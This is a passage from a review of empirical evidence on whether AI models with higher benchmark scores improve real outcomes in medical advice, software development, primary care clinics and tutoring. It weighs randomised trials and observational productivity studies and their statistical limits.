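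When given the medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

People had trouble both giving the models the right information and using the replies. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, people often didn't know which details the model needed, and small changes in wording led to very different answers. Bean and colleagues found that this could happen when a user mentioned that a headache had developed "suddenly", or that someone had returned from Saudi Arabia. A sudden severe headache is a warning sign of bleeding on the brain, but a person who doesn't know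 that may write only that their head hurts badly. The replies also tended to mix good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

The team found that two cheaper tests did not predict these failures: multiple-choice medical questions and simulated patients, which are language models that play the user.

The ChatBench experiment probably explains why simulated patients missed the problem. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, it did not reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated real users' accuracy. The correlation between simulated and real accuracy on individual questions was only about 0.4. After they trained the simulator on real conversations, the correlation rose to 0.63–0.65 on new questions. An untrained simulated patient probably describes the symptoms too completely and picks out the good advice too easily, so it seldom has the misunderstandings that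 real patients do.

All three models in the medical trial date from 2024, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to current chatbots. Newer models may ask for missing details or give clearer advice. They may also choose the right course of action more than 56.3% of the time, which would help even users who communicate poorly.

The user's training may also matter. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 medical students, found that those with AI identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students know better than most patients which details to report. The general public failed to benefit from models that already scored almost perfectly on licensing exams, so higher exam scores would be weak evidence that newer models would help them.

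### Developers who lost a model for 19 days

Hua's study of the Fable 5 suspension is closer to ordinary work than these experiments, because the developers chose their own tasks. But Hua did not randomly assign models to developers. The developers in the main group had all chosen to try Fable 5 within three days of its release, and they all lost access at the same time.

Hua therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how the merge rate changed for these developers with how it changed for the Opus 4.8 users. The effect of having Fable 5 is:

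effect = (β₁ + β₃) / 2

β₁ is how much higher the Fable 5 users' merge rate was in the three days before the suspension than during it, adjusted for each developer's usual rate and for changes that affected all developers on the same day. β₃ is the same comparison for the two weeks after access returned. Their average, the 1.4-point estimate, is the effect of Fable 5 only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Merge rates from before Fable 5's release are consistent with that assumption but too imprecise to confirm it.

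The group also did not always use Fable 5 when it had access. It named Fable 5 in 82.3% of its pull requests before the suspension, but in only 26.9% after the model returned. Adjusting for this, Hua estimates that using Fable 5 for a pull request raised its chance of being merged by 2.7 percentage points (-2.6 to 8.0).

The suspension analysis had little statistical power. Given its margin of error, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was about 4 points or more, which would mean merging more than half of the otherwise unmerged pull requests.

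The upgrades provide more data, but Hua calculates that detecting a 3-point change in merge rate from a single upgrade would take about 650 to 1,500 developers. The largest upgrade had 458 developers, so the main estimates pool several upgrades.

| Outcome | Usual level | Change after an upgrade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged within an hour | 78% | 0.0 points | -1.9 to 1.8 |
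| Pull requests with a failed automated check | 19% of those with checks | +0.3 points | -1.4 to 2.0 |
| Merged pull requests per developer per week | – | +2.4% | -4.9% to 10.2% |

The automated checks, which run a project's tests and try to build the program, are the best evidence for Hua's conclusion. Nearly a fifth of the pull requests that ran them failed at least one, so a better model had room to lower the failure rate, but the interval rules out a fall of more than 1.4 points. Developers might have hidden an improvement by giving the new models harder work, but Hua found no sign of this in the length of the descriptions, the number of files mentioned or the share of new features.

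The title *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* is stronger than the data allow. The weekly count of merged pull requests comes closest to measuring work done, and its interval includes an increase of 10%. The count also gives a two-line fix the same weight as a large feature, and the study did not measure how much of the developers' own time each change took. The data support only the narrower claim that Hua detected no increase in merged work among developers who were already merging nearly everything.

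Hua thinks the main reason is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a higher-scoring model would still be worth paying for at a firm where the current model often fails.

These results are compatible with Merali's 8% a year, although Hua contrasts the two. Each new model typically replaced its predecessor after about two months, so at 8% a year an upgrade would save only about 1.4% of the time a task takes. If developers spent all the saved time on more pull requests, their weekly count would also rise by about 1.4%, which is well inside Hua's interval and far too small for the study to detect.

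## Randomised trials of AI at work, in clinics and in schools

Few researchers have given some people a stronger model and others a weaker one, as Merali did. Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and several large ones have been run in companies, clinics and schools. These trials can show whether a model with high benchmark scores brings any benefit, but not whether a model with higher scores would bring more.

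### Experienced programmers

METR ran one of the best-known of these trials in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks they had chosen, on large open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were strong models for the time, and Anthropic had announced scores of 49% and 62% respectively on SWE-bench Verified.

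Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast savings of 39% and 38%. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mostly misjudged the effect of AI rather than the work itself. People's own reports of how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

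Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects well. The projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The models were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up the code.

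SWE-bench measures how often a model succeeds on its own, but the time it saves also depends on the person using it. Suppose a programmer spends c minutes instructing a model and checking its patch, and then does the task by hand in t minutes if the patch is no good. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time in minutes is:

c + (1 − p)t

This is less than t only if c is less than pt. In an invented example, the model succeeds 40% of the time, and instructing it and checking its work take 20 minutes. An expert who could do the task alone in 30 minutes averages 38 minutes with AI, 27% longer. A newcomer who would need two hours alone averages 92 minutes, a saving of 23%. If the success rate rose by ten points, the expert's average would fall by 3 minutes and the newcomer's by 12. In practice, a newcomer may need longer to check the patch, and a failed patch may still contain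 something useful.

The trial is therefore poor evidence about programmers in general. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for the ten who had also taken part in the first trial and the 47 new ones. Negative numbers mean AI saved time.

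| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers stayed out of the trial rather than do half of their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

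Missing tasks of this kind make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the true average saving is 25%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the remaining ones make up only a third of the trial's tasks, and the average saving measured falls to about 17%. Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one programmer finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was.

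In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD reanalysed METR's data to look for signs of this bias. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. That fits METR's explanation, since programmers had held back tasks where they expected large savings. But TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

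The returning programmers' result moved from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up within a year, but this does not isolate the effect of better models. The programmers also had more practice with AI, many had moved from asking for help inside an editor to handing whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code, and they submitted different tasks. Agents also made it difficult to measure time, because people often worked on something else while they waited. METR believes that AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

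### Faster work at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports a much better result with a simpler tool. It combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%, and the results varied between companies.

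If developers worked the same hours, completing 26% more tasks would mean spending about 21% less time on each (1 / 1.26 ≈ 0.79), whereas developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

| | METR's first trial | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Mostly chat and an agent in an editor | Suggestions for completing code |
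| People | 16 experts on their own projects | 4,867 company developers with varied experience |
| Choice by chance | For each task | For each developer |
| Outcome | Time on tasks chosen beforehand | Number of tasks completed |

The developers' experience probably matters a great deal. Less experienced developers at the companies used the assistant more and gained more from it, whereas METR deliberately recruited experts. The type of tool may matter too, because a developer can check a suggested line at a glance but has to read and test a patch that changes several files.

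The outcome measures also differ in how easily AI can inflate them. Becker and colleagues warn that developers with AI may split the same work into more pieces, which would raise the number of completed tasks without more work getting done. METR avoided this by having programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI. But fixing the tasks in advance excludes work that developers would attempt only because they have AI.

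AI tends to do best in trials where the task looks most like a benchmark. In a laboratory experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. The task needs no knowledge of an existing project, and the models' training data probably includes many similar programs.

Office work has fewer tasks that are easy to count. In a Microsoft trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, those with an AI assistant spent less time on email, but the overall pattern of their work barely changed. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but to cut meetings or divide up work differently they need agreement from colleagues, who may not have the assistant. Time spent on email is only indirectly related to what a firm produces, so the trial is weak evidence for or against an effect on output.

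### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to catch clinicians' mistakes. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As a clinical officer fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o reviews each stage and rates it green, yellow or red. The clinician still makes every decision and can ignore a yellow alert, but has to read and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

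*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Most of the team came from Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians judged the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, roughly a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error, which left a lot of room for improvement.

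In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference small enough to be chance. The estimated fall in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 did.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial, run between April and July 2025, that focused on patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not.

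After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted figure can point the other way because the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. At one, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If the first clinic's patients were sicker, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The interval includes an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, so the trial did not establish that AI Consult made patients healthier.

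It was also too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. With about 4,700 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI prevents more than a third of failures. If every failure came from a treatment error and AI prevented 13% of them, detecting the difference would take about 85,000 patients, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* similarly says that more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect modest effects on rare outcomes such as hospitalisation and death. It also notes that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so better decisions may have little effect on their health.

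Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had AI. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. However, Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in the prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

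Clinicians also left much of the tool's advice unused, as members of the public did in the Oxford medical trial. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts judged the clinician's response justified in 284. A test of the alerts alone would have given AI Consult a score of about 92%, but that score is a poor measure of how much of the advice reached patients.

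### AI tutors in schools and universities

Three 2026 trials of AI tutors produced very different results. Researchers measure the effects in standard deviations of students' scores. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 aged 13 and over | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
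| AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor | Course assistant built on GPT-4o |
| Who decided when to use it | Teachers, during lessons | Students, during set practice sessions | Students, in their own time |
| Amount of use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Median student wrote to it in 17% of exercises with a mistake | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual extra maths, often with other software | Usual teaching |
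| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | -0.37 |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone in which half of 48 classes used Gemini for two of their four weekly maths lessons. Teachers wrote the starting questions, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Google makes Gemini and ran the trial, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests. The gain was 0.26, with a wide interval of 0.03 to 0.49.

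Google and Fab AI equate this eight-week gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that students in poorer countries typically improve by only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) attributes 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress to reaching the target of 12 hours. This figure comes from an estimated gain of 0.38 standard deviations, which is roughly the average gain divided by the 69% of students who reached 12 hours. That calculation assumes that everyone who fell short learned nothing extra. The report's other estimate, 0.016 per hour of use, gives about 0.19 for 12 hours.

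The Tennessee trial lasted two school years. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose grades within each school to practise on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during daily remedial maths sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available throughout and gave hints instead of answers. Nearly all students tried it, but only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many others were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and some students asked for essays or jokes.

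AI probably contributed little to the small gains in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that scores rose by 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classes that used it most efficiently. In 14 of the 18 schools, the control groups used other practice software, so the trial compared two kinds of extra maths. It therefore can't isolate what the tutor added, but the gains are about what would be expected from the exercises alone.

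*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's provost asked for a trial before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course, and by 0.29 across all courses. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

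Students' use of the assistant seems unlikely to explain such a large fall. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access used it, and that about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole fall of 0.29 standard deviations came from the students who used it, they would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average (0.29 / 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class. The assistant's availability may have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance in how they graded. The trial had only 30 instructors, and the estimate across all courses was not significant at the 5% level.

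The assistant also did little tutoring. Instructors could switch it from direct answers to a mode that guides students towards a solution, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes, in a trial with 7,200 students. The instructors built coaches that ask questions, simulated people to interview, and practice for exams. Students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. Supervised exams are better evidence of learning than final grades, which can include homework. But the classes used 33 types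 of AI activity between them, and the trial was too small to tell which ones worked.

### The same model with different results

AI Consult was associated with fewer clinical errors and the Maryland assistant with lower grades, although both ran on GPT-4o and so had the same underlying benchmark scores. Clinics and universities differ in too many ways for this to be a fair comparison. A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised by Oreopoulos and Low, offers a fairer one. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Both versions used GPT-4, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted the difference between them.

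How much people use a tool depends strongly on how it fits into their routine. Penda's first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then made it run automatically. Khan Academy tried something similar in January 2026 by having Khanmigo open by default, but students in Tennessee did not write to it any more often. Students can ignore an open chat window, whereas clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert from AI Consult. In Sierra Leone, a teacher had set aside the lesson for using Gemini.

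How much a model's mistakes matter depends on who checks whose work. AI Consult checks the clinician's work, so a wrong alert usually wastes a few moments and a good one may prevent an error. In METR's first trial, programmers checked the model's work, and when they could use AI they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A model that is wrong half the time could still be useful for checking a person's work, but a nuisance when a person has to correct its drafts. Students are often the least able to check a model's answers, because they use a tutor for subjects they don't yet understand.

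There is no simple rule for whether beginners or experts gain most. Less experienced developers gained more at the three companies, but in Sierra Leone the students who were already good at maths gained more. Google and Fab AI suspect that weaker students had trouble with motivation, reading and using computers. Junior developers have fewer of these problems and can run the code to check that it works.

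Apart from the one based on Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two versions, these explanations come from differences between trials, and any of them could be wrong. The evidence is growing quickly, at least in education. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 papers that test cause and effect, up from 20 in the hub's March review.

With a small design change, trials like this could also test whether a higher benchmark score brings a larger benefit. AI Consult works with any general-purpose model, so Penda could randomly assign some clinicians GPT-4o and others a newer, higher-scoring model, and compare their errors. The higher-scoring model would not necessarily lead to fewer errors. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and considered fast feedback more important than the better answers that slower reasoning models give to hard medical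 questions. In early tests, advice sometimes arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, when it was awkward to change course.

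## Records of what software developers produce with successive tools

A randomised trial usually tests one tool, which is often out of date by the time the results appear. Records of everyday work cover more people and several generations of tools, so they can show whether output rises as the tools improve. Their weakness is that developers choose when to start using a tool, and researchers have to estimate what the same people would have produced without it.

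### Three generations of coding tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using their public activity and Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. It covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, the kind tested in the trials at three companies, arrived with GitHub Copilot in 2022. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which spread from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which arrived in May 2025, take on a whole task and return a pull request, as OpenAI's Codex can.

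Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time the previous year and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. People often try a new tool during a busy spell, so comparing them with idle developers would make the tool look better than it is. The team used developers from a year earlier because many who seemed to work without AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. The team then compared how far each developer's output had moved from their own average over the 11 weeks before adoption.

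The main measure of output is the commit, a saved bundle of related code changes. By weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, autocomplete had raised commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents wrote additional commits equal to 34% of a developer's usual number. The paper adds these increases to get its headline cumulative gains of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three. It did not follow any one group of developers through all three generations of tools.

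The 180% figure is an average of individual developers' percentage gains, so people who rarely commit code count as much as people who commit often. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Among the most active quarter of developers, who averaged more than 20 commits a week, the gains from the three kinds of tool add up to 90%.

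Busy spells do not seem to explain the results. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Commits jumped in the first weeks after people adopted either product, but they found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro and a lasting 23% increase for Docker. Docker may help developers, but even if busy spells caused the entire 23% increase, interactive agents would still have increased commits by about 86%. The estimate for autocomplete is also not far above the 26% gain in the randomised trials at three companies.

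The study covers only public projects, so it misses about three-quarters of the people who use Copilot's autonomous agent. But for the users it does identify, it captures 73% of their agent use.

### Do the gains follow model launches?

Demirer and colleagues examined whether developers' output rises when a better model comes out, using developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These developers' gain in commits fell from an early peak and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period, showed no such rise. They conclude that the growing gain from interactive agents comes mainly from better models rather than from developers' practice with the tools.

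The paper does not compare these gains with benchmark scores, but they can be roughly compared. Anthropic announced SWE-bench Verified scores of 72.5% for Opus 4, 74.5% for Opus 4.1 and 80.9% for Opus 4.5. The gain in commits stayed flat when the score rose by 2 points and increased when it rose by 6.4 points, as one would expect if the benchmark tracked usefulness.

That is only two increases in score, and other things changed at the same time. Anthropic kept updating Claude Code itself, many people ran it with the cheaper Sonnet models, and the chart covers only a few weeks after the launch of Opus 4.5. Commits are also an early step in producing software. Hua looked at a later step, merged pull requests, and detected no change after upgrades to higher-scoring models. So the timing suggests that better models raise output, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how much output to expect from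 each extra point of score.

Comparing tools instead of dates does not help much. Developers who adopted Claude Code raised their commits by 199%, and those who adopted Copilot's interactive agent raised theirs by 43%, but the paper's results cannot show whether Claude Code was the better tool or attracted developers who would have gained more from any agent.

### From lines of code to released software

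The gains shrink as work moves from commits to releases. Developers combine commits into pull requests and eventually package a project as a release, a numbered version for other people to use.

| What the study counts | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | About 290% |
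| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | About 30% |

The table has no figure for releases by autonomous agents because they can't publish releases. The other release figures cover only the minority of developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but hardly at all among adopters of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent.

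Part of the fall from lines to commits may occur because agents tend to write longer code than people do. Longer code would not explain the fall from commits to releases, but a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. A project that publishes every month will still have 12 releases a year if its developers put twice as many improvements into each, so the loss between writing code and shipping it may be smaller than the table suggests.

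### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people remain necessary at every stage. Each stage's output depends on what the previous stage supplies and on the work of checking and combining it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra supply of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Above 1, a large supply of code could mostly replace review. From the results for autocomplete, they estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which means extra code can do little to make up for a shortage of review.

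Consider a single stage, where X is AI-assisted code, H is human review and Y is finished output. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights on code and review:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(-1/3)

The power of -3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. At first X and H are both 1, so Y is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, while review (H) stays at 1, X⁻³ falls to about 0.046. Y is then (0.023 + 0.5)^(-1/3), or about 1.24, so nearly three times as much code yields only 24% more output. If X grew without limit, its term would approach zero and Y would approach only 0.5^(-1/3), or about 1.26. With X at 2.8, extra review would help far more than extra code, since raising H from 1 to 1.5 lifts Y from 1.24 to 1.80.

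The equal weights are only illustrative. The paper's model has six layers, one for each row of the table, and gives the output of the layer below a weight of about 0.75. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code and applying the formula five times gives these gains:

| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
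| Measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

With these weights, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, the agents must also help with later stages, such as preparing and reviewing pull requests.

The good fit is a weak test of the theory because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. The paper calls the model highly stylised. The model also holds human effort fixed, although a firm short of reviewers could move people from writing code to checking it.

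*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

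If review is the bottleneck, a model with a higher benchmark score will add little to what a firm ships if reviewers still have just as much to check, but it could add a lot if its patches are easier to trust. SWE-bench tests whether a patch works and doesn't measure how long a person needs to be sure of it.

### More apps, but no more use

A release may still have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also examined app stores. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although that rise began before agents became common. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

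Total use of new apps did not rise. The team measured use by adding up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly stable for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings grew from about 79% to 86%.

The paper takes this growing share as evidence that the extra apps did not serve people with unusual needs any better. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least 10 ratings still rose by a third (2 × 14 / 21 ≈ 1.33). Some people may also have switched to an app that suits them better without using apps more than before.

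The stores' data also don't establish why total use stayed flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have little attention to spare and need time to discover new ones. The data leave out software that firms write for their own use.

### Pull requests at Microsoft

Inside a company, researchers can see exactly who used which tool and when. In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers began using two agents that work from typed commands, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They already had Copilot in their code editors, so any gain from the new agents is in addition to what existing AI tools provided.

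Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January. They used the output of colleagues who never adopted either agent to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents. The estimate came from a statistical model of how the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 15 months. Over almost four months, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than estimated (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

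Selection is the main threat to this estimate. Among engineers offered Copilot CLI, those who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. The projection accounts for such lasting differences, but not for events that affected only the adopters, such as a product launch. As a check, the team ran the analysis as if the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025 and found an effect of -1.1% (-10.6% to 8.6%), so the adopters were not already pulling ahead that autumn. They may still have tried the agents in January because they had a lot of code to write that month.

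The 24% increase at Microsoft is much smaller than the 65% rise in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found with interactive agents. Microsoft's sample excluded engineers who seldom merged code, and similar developers made the largest percentage gains in the GitHub data. The two studies also had different baselines, since many of the GitHub developers may have used little or no AI beforehand.

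Developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code, but Microsoft's engineers merged more pull requests in weeks when they used GitHub Copilot CLI. Compared with their own weeks without either tool, they merged 24.9% more with Copilot CLI and 11.4% more with Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's way of working better. They also acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

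Another problem is that people may use AI most in busy weeks, when they would finish more work anyway. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) deals with this by comparing each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves over 43 weeks of 2025, while holding constant the hours they spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in the heaviest weeks. These figures could be too low, because comparing weeks with equal hours leaves out any time that Copilot saved.

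Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks for other explanations. An engineer's heavy use of Copilot coincided with only 1% to 2% more pull requests by teammates, so team deadlines are an unlikely cause. Use of Copilot in Word, Excel and other office programs had almost no relation to pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely cause too. Engineers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched at least seven files. They also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they were not writing more by reviewing less.

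The study can't rule out that engineers had easier tasks or were more motivated in weeks of heavy Copilot use. It also measures use by counting every suggestion Copilot makes, and autocomplete makes suggestions as people type. An engineer who spends 20 hours writing new code will trigger more suggestions than one who spends 20 hours hunting for a bug, and will probably open more pull requests, even if Copilot helps with neither task. The 40.5% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a firm told everyone to use Copilot more.

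Neither Microsoft study measures the value of the extra pull requests. Both count a small fix the same as a large feature, as Hua's study does. Additional code needs maintenance, and agents can be expensive to run. Murphy-Hill and colleagues leave open whether the extra output justified its cost or improved the software.

### What company and national figures can detect

Executives report much smaller effects on whole firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

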